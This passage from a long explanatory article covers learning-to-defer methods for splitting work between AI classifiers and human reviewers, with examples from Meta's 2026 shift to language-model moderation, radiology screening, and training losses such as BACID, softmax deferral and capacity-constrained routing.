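Lastly, Lykouris and Weng object that the AI can learn only from posts sent to reviewers, because only those posts receive labels, a problem known as selective labels. They illustrate it with a version of their own system that uses optimistic estimates of how much a review would save. Text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but the system starts with no labels for videos. Text posts stay in view much longer, so their queue is always longer and reviewers always take from it. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos, so the AI's estimate of how harmful videos are stayed at zero and it left them all up. To prevent this,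 Lykouris and Weng reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type that the AI cannot yet classify.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

The rule that Lykouris and Weng propose is called BACID, short for balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay. When a post arrives, the AI provisionally keeps or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss. The system then adds it to the review queue if

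β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the avoidable loss per period, ℓ is the number of periods during which people will view the post, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight. The product r · ℓ is what an immediate review would save over the post's lifetime. Q stands in for the delay that one more post would cause to others. When a reviewer becomes free, she gets the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

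Suppose posts of types A and B both stay in view for 50 periods. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime, so β is 1/√100, or 0.1. The left-hand side is then 0.5 for type A and 5 for type B. A type A post joins the queue only if no other type A post is waiting. A type B post joins if no more than five type B posts are waiting. If half the reviewers go home, the queues fill up and the rule admits fewer posts. The rule needs no forecast of staffing or arrivals, because the length of the queue already reflects both. In Chow's terms, BACID is a reject option whose penalty rises and falls with the length of the queue.

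Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by its average regret, which is its average loss per period minus that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark has the same number of reviewers but no delay between choosing a post for review and reviewing it. They first show why two simple policies do badly when, for example, one post arrives every period and the reviewer can handle only one every two periods. If the AI decides everything, the reviewer's capacity goes unused. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows without limit, and eventually she gets to each post only after people have stopped viewing it. In both cases the regret grows in proportion to ℓ, the lifetime of a post. A fixed threshold can do as badly as the AI alone, because long runs of posts may all fall outside it.

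Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, BACID's regret is at most w√(Kℓ) + K, where ℓ is how long posts stay in view, K is the number of post types, and w is the length of the window over which the benchmark may match posts with reviewers. If posts stay in view four times as long, the main term doubles, while the regret of the simple policies can quadruple. Lykouris and Weng also construct a setting in which no deterministic rule of a fixed form can have a regret below √ℓ/6, so the dependence on ℓ cannot be improved in general. The dependence on K is a weakness, since a real platform has a huge number of types. A later version of the rule groups types that take about the same time to review and counts all the posts waiting in the group.

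The simulation of BACID used two types of post and changing staff levels. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and this cycle repeated for 500,000 periods. Even at full strength, the reviewers could handle at most three-quarters of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes between 50 and 500 periods, while the regret of the five rival rules generally rose in proportion to the lifetime. One rival adjusted the share of posts it admitted to current arrivals and staffing but ignored the queue, so its poor result suggests that queue length is useful information. However, the simulated posts followed the model's assumptions exactly, and BACID was given the distribution of costs for each type. The simulation supports the reasoning behind BACID but does not show how much a real platform would gain.

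The model's most questionable assumption is that a reviewer always sees a post's true cost. In Mozannar and Sontag's rule, this would give the reviewer a 100% chance of being right and make the comparison of skill unnecessary. BACID therefore has more in common with the older work on rejection than with learning to defer, despite the paper's title. Suppose instead that reviewers misjudge one in five type B posts. Each error causes a loss of 4, so a review leaves an expected loss of 0.8 and saves only 0.2 instead of 1. If they misjudge one in four, reviewing type B posts saves nothing, and the platform should send type A posts for review instead. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge the problem and list scheduling posts among fallible reviewers as their first open question.

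### Language models take over review work

By 2026 Meta was claiming that its AI made fewer mistakes than its reviewers. In March it announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among those companies and reports that Meta had recently begun testing tools built on large language models. In the announcement, quoted by RTÉ, Meta said technology was better suited to repetitive review of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

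Meta said people would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement (Briefly, *Meta will move away from human content moderators*). Meta also updated its published policy on 19 March. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the policy commits the company to putting AI first only once it consistently outperforms existing methods in all tests.

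In the system that Makhijani and colleagues described, a classifier handled the clear cases and a person reviewed the uncertain ones. A language model can now handle many of those uncertain cases. Older classifiers are still in use. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which summarises staff accounts in the Guardian, describes a combination of large language models and older algorithms that filter and classify content.

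The Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced people on about half of Meta's human review requests, and that for some content types the share could exceed 90% by the end of the year. Summaries of the report differ on when the first half was replaced. World Journal says "this year", meaning 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives no date. 2026 is more plausible, because Bloomberg Government described the language-model tools as newly in testing in March of that year.

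The summaries also differ on who gave the figures and how much they cover. Social Media Today attributes the 50% to Meta and applies the 90% target to Meta's review tasks in general. World Journal attributes both figures to people familiar with the matter and limits the 90% target to certain types of content, as do heise online and The Decoder. Even with that limit, the change is large for a single year. The same sources expected it to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said it was making better use of fast-improving technology.

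In July 2026, TikTok too announced plans to cut 300 jobs, which RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) presents as part of a wider replacement of moderators by AI.

### Complaints from staff and users

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published anonymous accounts from Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams", some of which had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. They said the automated systems misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They added that each fault affects more users because the AI works so much faster than a person. Earlier that year, an insider quoted by The Decoder had also said that the models removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

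Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. It denied enforcing its rules selectively against political groups or activists, and pointed out that users can appeal. According to Arab48, Meta said most account removals in Brazil around the presidential election followed court orders or electoral rules.

Counts of wrongful removals do not settle the dispute. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Arab48 and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) compare this with 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. That comparison is wrong because only 514 of the 657 incidents were on Meta's platforms, according to Infobae's more detailed account. The rise from 210 to 514 is still steep, but it covers only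 the incidents that one group documented, and some of it may come from more people knowing where to complain. Infobae also points out that the count doesn't show that each decision was a mistake or that an AI made it.

Employees also said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, even for users who knew someone inside the company. Of the 296 cases in Repro Uncensored's records that mention an appeal, only 98 have a documented response, and that response may not have come from a person. If a platform cuts human review before the decision, it relies more on appeals to catch errors, so losing appeals as well does more harm than it otherwise would.

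Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, had already recommended on 4 June that users with disabled accounts get clearer explanations and more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases. This would keep a person at the final stage regardless of what the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, but it leaves open how to recognise a difficult case.

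### What an average comparison leaves out

Meta's 13% figure comes from its own tests. Infobae found no independent check of these tests and no description of how the company ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Even if the figure is accurate, it compares two averages and does not show which posts people still judge better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform tests people and a language model on the same 1,000 posts:

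| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 80 | 47 |
| Other languages | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but twice as many on posts in languages other than English. Replacing everyone with the model leaves 87 mistakes. Giving the model the English posts and people the rest leaves 67, with a deferral rate of only 20%. A platform that looked only at the averages would replace everyone with the model and make 20 more mistakes than necessary.

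Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its results look like this. The staff accounts suggest that the models do worse outside English, whereas The Decoder reports that they are supposed to handle nuance better than older classifiers and cover more languages. Both could be true, because the models could be better than the older classifiers without being better than a reviewer who speaks the language.

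Meta's figures suggest that the models' performance varies considerably between kinds of content. daily.dev, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that in early tests announced in March, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and reduced errors by more than 60%. If Meta measured this the same way as the later average of 13%, the models must have done worse than average on some other kinds of content, and possibly worse than people.

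Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally serious. In the earlier example, one mistake on a type B post does as much damage as twenty on type A, so a model with fewer mistakes overall could still do more harm. Meta's rule that people decide the most serious cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts, partly addresses this. But it assigns decisions by their seriousness, and people are not necessarily more accurate than the model on the most serious ones.

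For a finer comparison, Meta would need to have people and the model judge the same posts, then score both against answers that experts accept, which is difficult where experts disagree. The comparison will also become harder as automation spreads. The Decoder reports that Meta trained its models on the past decisions of human reviewers. Where the models take over 90% of a content type, reviewers will produce far fewer new decisions for training the next model and for checking where people still do better. Meta had also been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. A record of where one model makes mistakes may not apply to its replacement.

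## How a handover rule can be trained

A trained router estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right on each case, which today's rules don't do. The router learns to do this from past cases with records of what the AI could see, the true answer and the reviewer's answer.

### The objective and the best rule

Training starts from a definition of what the system should keep low. If the AI keeps a case, the system pays 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. If a reviewer takes the case, the system pays 1 if she is wrong, plus a charge c for her time whether she is right or not. Mozannar and Sontag call the average of these payments the system loss:

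L = E[ 1{AI wrong} · 1{AI decides} + (1{reviewer wrong} + c) · 1{reviewer decides} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

Comparing the two payments for a single case x gives the rule introduced earlier, with the charge added. If the AI keeps the case, it should give the most probable answer, so its expected payment is 1 − max P(Y = y | x). If the reviewer takes it, the expected payment is 1 − P(M = Y | x) + c, where M is her answer. Handing over is at least as good when

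P(M = Y | x) − c ≥ max P(Y = y | x).

The rule hands a case to the reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right, minus the penalty for handing over, is at least the AI's highest class probability. Each decision affects the loss on that case only, so applying the rule case by case also minimises the total loss.

Suppose a scan has a 0.7 probability of being normal and a 0.3 probability of showing cancer, and the reviewer is right on 80% of scans like it. If the AI calls the scan normal, its expected loss is 0.3. The expected loss from using the reviewer is 0.2 plus the handover penalty c, so handing over is worthwhile as long as c is no more than 0.1.

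### Why training uses a substitute loss

Nobody knows these probabilities, so a program has to learn them from data. To train a neural network, the program repeatedly works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The system loss gives the program no direction in which to adjust the AI. If the AI's estimate of the chance of cancer rises from 0.48 to 0.49, it still answers "normal" and the loss stays the same. The loss jumps only when the estimate passes 0.5. Mozannar and Sontag note that searching for the minimum by other means is computationally hard.

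Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the real loss in training. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, leads to the same decisions as the best rule. The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent. Earlier researchers had found consistent surrogates for the reject option, but only for tasks with two possible answers.

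### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer that the network can give. A network that tells K classes apart gets K + 1 outputs, and a standard function called softmax turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a training case with true answer y and reviewer's answer m, the loss is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

where q is the network's output for each option. The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the true class. The second applies only if the reviewer was right, and falls as the network puts more weight on deferring. In use, the system hands a case over if "defer" has the largest output, and otherwise the class with the largest output is the AI's answer.

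In the example above, the average loss over many scans of this kind is

−0.7 log q(normal) − 0.3 log q(cancer) − 0.8 log q(defer).

The three weights add up to 1.8, but the outputs have to add up to 1. A sum of this form is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, so the ideal outputs are the weights divided by 1.8.

| Option | Weight | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 0.389 |
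| Cancer | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| Defer | 0.8 | 0.444 |

"Defer" has the largest output, so the reviewer gets the scan. This loss is consistent because dividing every weight by the same number keeps the weights in the same order. If the reviewer were right on only 60% of such scans, the ideal outputs would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the AI would keep the scans.

The table leaves out the charge c. Mozannar and Sontag include costs by weighting each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost for that case. With c at 0.15, the average weights become 0.73, 0.33 and 0.68, and the AI keeps the scan, as the best rule requires.

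### Recovering the reviewer's accuracy

The network's "defer" output also gives an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. If she is right with probability p, the ideal output is p / (1 + p), so dividing the output by one minus the output gives p. In the example, 0.444 / 0.556 gives the original 0.8.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed that this can fail when a network's outputs are not ideal. Even for a reviewer who is always right, the ideal output for "defer" is only 0.5, but softmax allows the actual output to go higher. An output of 0.6 would imply that the reviewer's accuracy is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%.

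Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate of the reviewer's accuracy exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped these values at 100%, the estimates differed from the reviewer's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average and were too high.

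The handovers may still be correct, because they depend only on which output is largest. But the error matters if a hospital wants to change the charge for a review after training, or to tell patients how often the reviewer is likely to be wrong.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative, the one-versus-all loss, splits the task into separate yes-or-no questions. One output estimates whether the scan is normal, another whether it shows cancer, and a third whether the reviewer will be right. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) converts each raw score g separately into a probability between 0 and 1. The method reduced the calibration error on the same test to 3.01 points, and the loss is also consistent. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method may do worse when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than the others, as cancer is in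 screening.

### Three ways to build the system

The simplest system applies thresholds to a finished model's score. The thresholds can be trained too. Madras and colleagues describe choosing two of them once the model is complete. They can then reflect how well the reviewer does on cases with different scores, but the rule treats any two cases with the same score alike.

In two-stage training, the model also stays fixed, but a separate router learns to choose between it and the reviewer. The router can use the image or text as well as the score, so it can learn that the reviewer is good at one kind of case and poor at another.

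In joint training, the model and the router learn together, so the model can give up accuracy on cases that will go to the reviewer anyway and concentrate on the rest.

An invented example shows how much each step can improve accuracy. The cases are split equally between group 1 and group 2. The AI is too simple to do its best on both groups. It can be right on 80% of each group, or on 90% of group 1 and 65% of group 2. The reviewer is right on 70% of group 1 and 95% of group 2. Each system hands over half the cases to the reviewer.

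| | AI on group 1 | AI on group 2 | Combined system | AI with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 80% | 80% | 81.25% | 80% |
| Two-stage | 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Joint | 90% | 65% | 92.5% | 77.5% |

The threshold gains little because the AI is 80% confident on every case, so choosing which cases to hand over by confidence is no better than choosing at random. The two-stage router sends group 2 to the reviewer. Joint training also sends group 2 to the reviewer, but its AI has specialised in group 1. Someone who trained the AI first would not choose this specialised AI, because it is less accurate across all cases.

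Mozannar and Sontag make the same argument with a model that can only draw a straight line between two classes. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, where no straight line can separate the classes. A model trained by itself is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither, whereas a jointly trained one can leave the larger group to the reviewer and separate the classes in the smaller group well. Their loss still pushes the AI towards the right answer on every case, so they add an optional setting that gives less weight to cases the reviewer gets right. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is no longer consistent when this setting is used.

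Joint training has an advantage only when the AI has to compromise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best classifier is the same whether or not there is a reviewer. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) set limits on the gap between two-stage and joint training for tasks with two answers. They measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that this kind of model can label in every possible way. If the AI's VC dimension is d and the router's is k, two-stage training does worse than joint training by at least 1/(d + 1) on some problem. If the designer chooses the kinds of model well, the gap is never more than k/d. With d = 9 and k = 2, the worst case is therefore between 10 and 22 percentage points. For a network with a VC dimension in the millions, both limits are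 close to zero.

Two-stage training can also make better use of data. Joint training needs the reviewer's answer on every case it uses. If a hospital has the true answer for 100,000 scans but one radiologist's independent reading of only 2,000, joint training can use only those 2,000. Two-stage training can use the other 98,000 to train the AI and keep the 2,000 for the router. Charusaie and colleagues show that this split can give better error guarantees when the AI is flexible enough to represent the best classifier.

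Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training for real deployments because a jointly trained model is weakest on the cases it would normally hand over, which leaves the system vulnerable when reviewers are unavailable. In the table, the jointly trained AI performs worst of the three when working alone. A hospital with unfilled night shifts might reasonably prefer the two-stage system despite its lower combined accuracy.

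The buyer of a closed model cannot use joint training, which requires changing the model's weights. A screening programme that licenses commercial software usually receives only its scores and marks. It can adjust thresholds, or train its own router if it has the software's output, the reviewers' decisions and the true answers for the same cases. It would also need to recheck the router after every software update. A platform that builds its own classifiers, as Meta does, can use all three methods.

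### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the router also chooses who gets the case. The best rule gives the case to the AI if its highest class probability exceeds the accuracy of the best reviewer for that case, and to that reviewer otherwise. The obvious way to train this is to add a "defer" output for each reviewer to the classifier's softmax.

This makes training harder with each added reviewer. Suppose the scan from the earlier example could go to any of ten radiologists, each right 80% of the time. The weights now add up to 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9, so the ideal output is 0.078 for "normal" and 0.089 for each radiologist. The decision is still correct, but the margin has shrunk from 0.056 to 0.011, so a much smaller training error could reverse it.

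Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, identify a second problem with the loss, which has one term for the true class and one for each reviewer who was right. If six of eight reviewers were right on a case, that case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Cases that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and the network learns less about cases where the choice of decision maker matters. This is a form of underfitting, in which a model fails to learn patterns in its training data.

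Several proposed fixes cause new problems. PiCCE counts only the correct reviewer whose score is already highest. This stops the extra weighting, but training then lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. A reviewer who gets slightly ahead by chance early in training can stay ahead, and the system may never learn to use a specialist. The asymmetric softmax gives valid probabilities, but errors in predicting the reviewers interfere with the class scores. The one-versus-all loss keeps the outputs separate, but its class probabilities may not add up to 1.

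Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each reviewer. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with simulated reviewers whose skills largely overlapped:

| Combined accuracy | 8 reviewers | 16 reviewers | 32 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
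| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

With the older methods in the table, adding reviewers made the system less accurate than the AI alone. Separate outputs avoided this, but were only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone. Separate outputs also performed best with real human annotators on a related set of images.

A third test used records of forest cover, with five other models as the reviewers. A system trained with a loss that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025 handed over every case. With separate outputs, the combined accuracy was 93.4%, while the system's own classifier scored 94.1%. If both figures cover the same test cases, the handovers made the system slightly less accurate.

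Separating the outputs also removes most of the intended benefit of joint training. The part of the loss that trains the class scores contains no information about the reviewers, so the AI can adapt to them only through the network layers that all the outputs share. The result is close to the older approach of estimating the AI's and the reviewer's confidence separately, which Mozannar and Sontag criticised in 2020 for this reason. For a large model that has little to gain from specialising, stable training is probably worth more than adapting to the reviewers.

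### Reviewers who were not in the training data

All of these methods learn about particular people, but hospital staff change. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a shortage. A router trained on the regular staff has no data on her strengths.

One option is to treat the radiologist as average. Suppose half of all radiologists are right on 95% of one kind of scan and the other half on 65%, while the AI is right on 82%. Radiologists average 80%, so a router that uses only this average would never hand them these scans. A router that distinguished the two groups would hand the scans over whenever one of the better radiologists was on duty. If the two groups worked equally often, accuracy would rise from 82% to 88.5%.

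Tailor and colleagues give the router a small set of cases that the new reviewer has already decided, along with the true answers. They train it on many different reviewers so it learns to adjust to a new one from a few examples. One version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case. In the staffing example, the visiting radiologist might read a few dozen old scans before her first shift. The method assumes that she comes from the same population as the reviewers in the training data, which is plausible for people with similar training but less so for a general doctor standing in for a breast specialist.

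### Limited reviewer time

The best reviewer cannot take every case, so the system needs a way to ration her time. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derive the best rule when each decision maker has to handle a fixed share of cases. The system subtracts a price from each one's expected accuracy and gives the case to whichever has the highest result:

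choose the decision maker a with the largest μₐ(x) − λₐ

where μₐ(x) is the accuracy of a on cases like x, and λₐ is the price of using a. Economists call this a shadow price, because nobody pays it. Its job is to make the shares come out right.

With one AI and one reviewer, this is the earlier rule with the charge c set by the workload. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of case, and the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the AI's by 20, 10, 4, −5 and −15 percentage points. With unlimited time and no charge, she should take the first three kinds. If she has time for only 20% of cases, any charge between 0.10 and 0.20 gives her only the first kind. This raises accuracy by 4 points over the AI alone, whereas giving her a random 20% of cases would raise it by 0.56. Because the available time determines the charge, the manager doesn't need to know what an hour of review is worth.

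The shares in Wu and colleagues' model are exact targets, not upper limits. If a policy required the reviewer in this example to take 80% of cases, the charge would have to be negative, and she would also get the kind of case on which she is 5 points worse than the AI.

In practice, neither the decision makers' accuracies nor the amounts to subtract for workload are known in advance, so Wu and colleagues learn both as cases arrive. They keep a counter for each decision maker. For a reviewer with a target of 10% of cases, the counter rises by 0.9 whenever she gets a case and falls by 0.1 whenever she doesn't, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from her estimated accuracy, so it sends her less work after a busy spell. Lykouris and Weng's moderation rule uses the length of the real queue similarly. The main version of Wu and colleagues' method assumes that the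 true answer arrives straight after each decision. That may be possible when a policy expert checks a post the same day, but a missed cancer can go undetected for years.

A long-run share of cases is too loose for planning a shift, because a reviewer who averages 50 a day could still receive 200 on Monday. Alves and colleagues therefore divide cases into batches, such as one day's work, and set a limit for each reviewer in each batch. The system applies these limits only when it assigns cases, so a manager can change them without retraining.

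The system then has to assign the whole batch together. Suppose a senior and a junior radiologist each have time for one more scan. On the first scan, the senior is right with probability 0.95 and the junior with probability 0.90. On the second, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. A router that takes the scans in order gives the first to the senior and the second to the junior, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Swapping the two scans raises this to 1.80. Alves and colleagues use a standard optimisation program to find the best assignment for the batch, with a time limit because confirming an exact solution can take very long.

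The method has two stages and needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case. A single model takes a reviewer's identity as one of its inputs and estimates how likely that reviewer is to be right, so it can learn from the whole team's records. It also gives more weight to more serious mistakes.

They tested it on simulated bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI, and report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical setting, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a one-versus-all router that sent alerts to the next-best reviewer when its first choice was full, and 3.4 with their method.

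In another of the six settings, the method did no better than random assignment. When false alarms carried a very small penalty, the estimates of which analyst would be right ranked cases worse than chance. The test also gave the AI only about a tenth of the cases, the same share as each analyst, to see how well the system could model people. This is a reasonable way to test the assignment method, but it doesn't show how much a team would save if the AI's share were not limited.

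Alves and colleagues also point out that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate goes up and she may look worse than other analysts. They suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for training the router.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

A router can also decide what information the reviewer gets with the case, such as earlier films or the AI's marks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose the reviewer and this extra information, or advice, together, before anyone has seen the advice. For each combination, the best rule adds the reviewer's expected error to the fees for the reviewer and the advice, then picks the combination with the lowest total.

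The best reviewer can depend on what advice is available. Suppose a general radiologist misreads 12% of certain scans without earlier films and 5% with them, while a specialist misreads 8% without and 7% with. If one error costs 1 unit, the specialist's extra fee is 0.03 units and fetching the films costs 0.02.

| | Without films | With films |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologist | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Specialist | 0.11 | 0.12 |

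Without films, the specialist is the better choice, but giving the films to the general radiologist is cheaper than using either reviewer without them. A system that chose the reviewer before the advice would pick the specialist and miss the cheaper option.

A natural surrogate for training the two choices together multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of reviewer by another for the choice of advice, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that this product can favour the wrong reviewer. In their example, the first reviewer's loss is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way, so the system should use the first reviewer without advice. When the smooth losses are exponential, the surrogate scores each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of her two losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the surrogate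 picks the second reviewer. It counts the first reviewer's high loss with advice against her, even though the best rule would not give her advice.

A single softmax with an output for every pair of reviewer and advice avoids this fault, but it uses data poorly when most training records contain only some of the advice. Montreuil and colleagues propose using one reviewer without advice as a reference, since her result is available for every record. The model estimates how often she is wrong, and how often each other option is wrong on the cases she gets right and on those she gets wrong. If she is wrong on 20% of cases, and another option is wrong on 10% of the cases she gets right and 60% of those she gets wrong, that option's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Records with missing advice still help to estimate the reference reviewer's error rate.

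In their experiments on fact-checking and buying sensitive personal data, this method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried when all the advice was available in training. They measured this on the same development data they used to choose the reference, so the comparison may be somewhat flattering.

The method is harder to apply to people because it requires every reviewer to judge every training record without advice, and then assumes that the system can show the same reviewer the same case again with advice added. Unlike a program, a radiologist can't repeat the task from scratch, because she will remember her first answer.

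## The labels that training needs and why they are missing

To train a router, a hospital or platform needs past cases that each include the input, the AI's output, the decision of the reviewer who would receive the case, and a ground truth that does not come from that reviewer. The first two are easy to get, because anyone who has kept the images or posts can run the current software on them again. Ordinary records usually lack the reviewer's decision, the independent ground truth, or both.

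The reviewer's recorded decisions must be made under the conditions in which she will work. If the router will send her scans without the AI's output, the record has to show what she decided without it. The radiologists in MASAI's AI group saw the AI's score from the start, so their 61,248 readings don't show how often they would have been right alone. PRAIM came closer to recording unaided decisions because it captured the radiologist's first decision before its safety net raised an alert. The alert appeared only after she had judged a scan unsuspicious, although she could already see that the scan had no "normal" tag.

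### Cases that nobody checked

A woman who is not recalled after screening has no biopsy, so her record contains no proof that she was healthy. Some missed cancers are found between screening rounds, as interval cancers, and others at a later round, when it is hard to tell whether they were visible on the earlier scan.

These gaps favour whoever made the original decisions. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, of which 10 show cancer. She recalls 7 of the women with cancer and misses 3. The AI would have flagged 8 of the women with cancer, 6 whom she recalled and 2 whom she missed. One of those 2 later develops symptoms.

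| Source of the ground truth | Known cancers | Radiologist's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies after recall | 7 | 100% | 86% |
| Biopsies and later symptoms | 8 | 88% | 88% |
| Every cancer | 10 | 70% | 80% |

Judged by biopsies alone, the radiologist seems perfect and the AI's two extra finds count as false alarms. A router trained on those records would send her too many scans. Lykouris and Weng described this selective labels problem in content moderation, where the AI never learned about videos because reviewers never saw any.

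Double reading supplies some of the missing labels, because the second radiologist may recall a patient whose cancer the first missed. Cancers that both readers miss still have no label, and a different kind of reader, such as an AI, would be most useful for finding those. Random checks of cleared scans would also help, but slowly. At the rate MASAI's radiologists found cancer in scans scored 1 to 7, checking 10,000 such scans would find about two cancers.

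A platform can label any post by paying someone to review it, so it could check a random sample of the posts its AI leaves up. The harder problem is that the reviewer's verdict often serves as the ground truth. She is then right by definition, and P(M = Y | x) equals 1 for every post. The best rule from the previous section then hands a case over whenever

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ 1 − c.

This is Chow's reject option, with the charge for a review as the rejection loss. A platform that trains a router on such records will get a confidence threshold, however sophisticated the training method, because the reviewer is never wrong in those records. Successful appeals expose some of the reviewer's errors, but these are mostly wrongful removals.

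### The Collab-CXR dataset

Researchers without access to hospital records depend on public datasets, and few of these contain readings by named individuals alongside a separate ground truth. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, call Collab-CXR the only suitable one. It contains 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read with and without AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reports the experiment that produced the readings. According to that paper, the X-rays come from Stanford University's healthcare system, and researchers have to sign a data use agreement to get them.

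"Only suitable" is true if a study needs real readings of both kinds, as theirs did. Their further claim to be the first to test learning to defer on medical images with human readings is wrong. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) had already used individual radiologists' unassisted readings of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a panel of other radiologists supplying the ground truth.

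Accounts of Collab-CXR differ on how many radiologists read the X-rays. Sun and colleagues write of "up to 10 radiologists". Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, counts 227, who made 493,710 evaluations under four conditions: the image alone, with the patient's history, with AI, or with both. Sun and colleagues seem to mean ten in total, since they say that training a router for each radiologist would mean ten routers, though ten could be the most who read any one image. Patel's figure is more plausible for that many evaluations. Sun and colleagues' preprint also wrongly credits the AI predictions to CheXbert, a program that extracts labels from written radiology reports. *Heterogeneity and predictors* says they came from CheXpert, a model trained on X-rays.

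Each X-ray was read by a different mix of radiologists, so a separate router for each radiologist would have had very little training data. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the readings into one probability for each image and finding. They acknowledge that this hides differences between radiologists. If one radiologist is right on 95% of fracture cases and 70% of cases of fluid around the lungs, and another has the reverse accuracies, the average is 82.5% on both, and the router can't learn which of them to ask.

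Pooling can also overstate the accuracy of the reviewer on duty. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A router trained on the vote would be based on 89.6% accuracy when a single radiologist achieves 80%, so it would hand over too many cases. Real radiologists' errors overlap, so the overstatement is probably smaller in practice.

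The dataset is also small. Radiologists judged 106 findings, but the AI covered only 14, which leaves 4,536 image-finding pairs. These pairs provide less information than 4,536 separate cases would, because findings on the same X-ray are related. This may be enough data to learn that the AI is better at one finding and radiologists at another, but it is very little for learning which images should go to the AI and which to a radiologist.

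### Simulated reviewers

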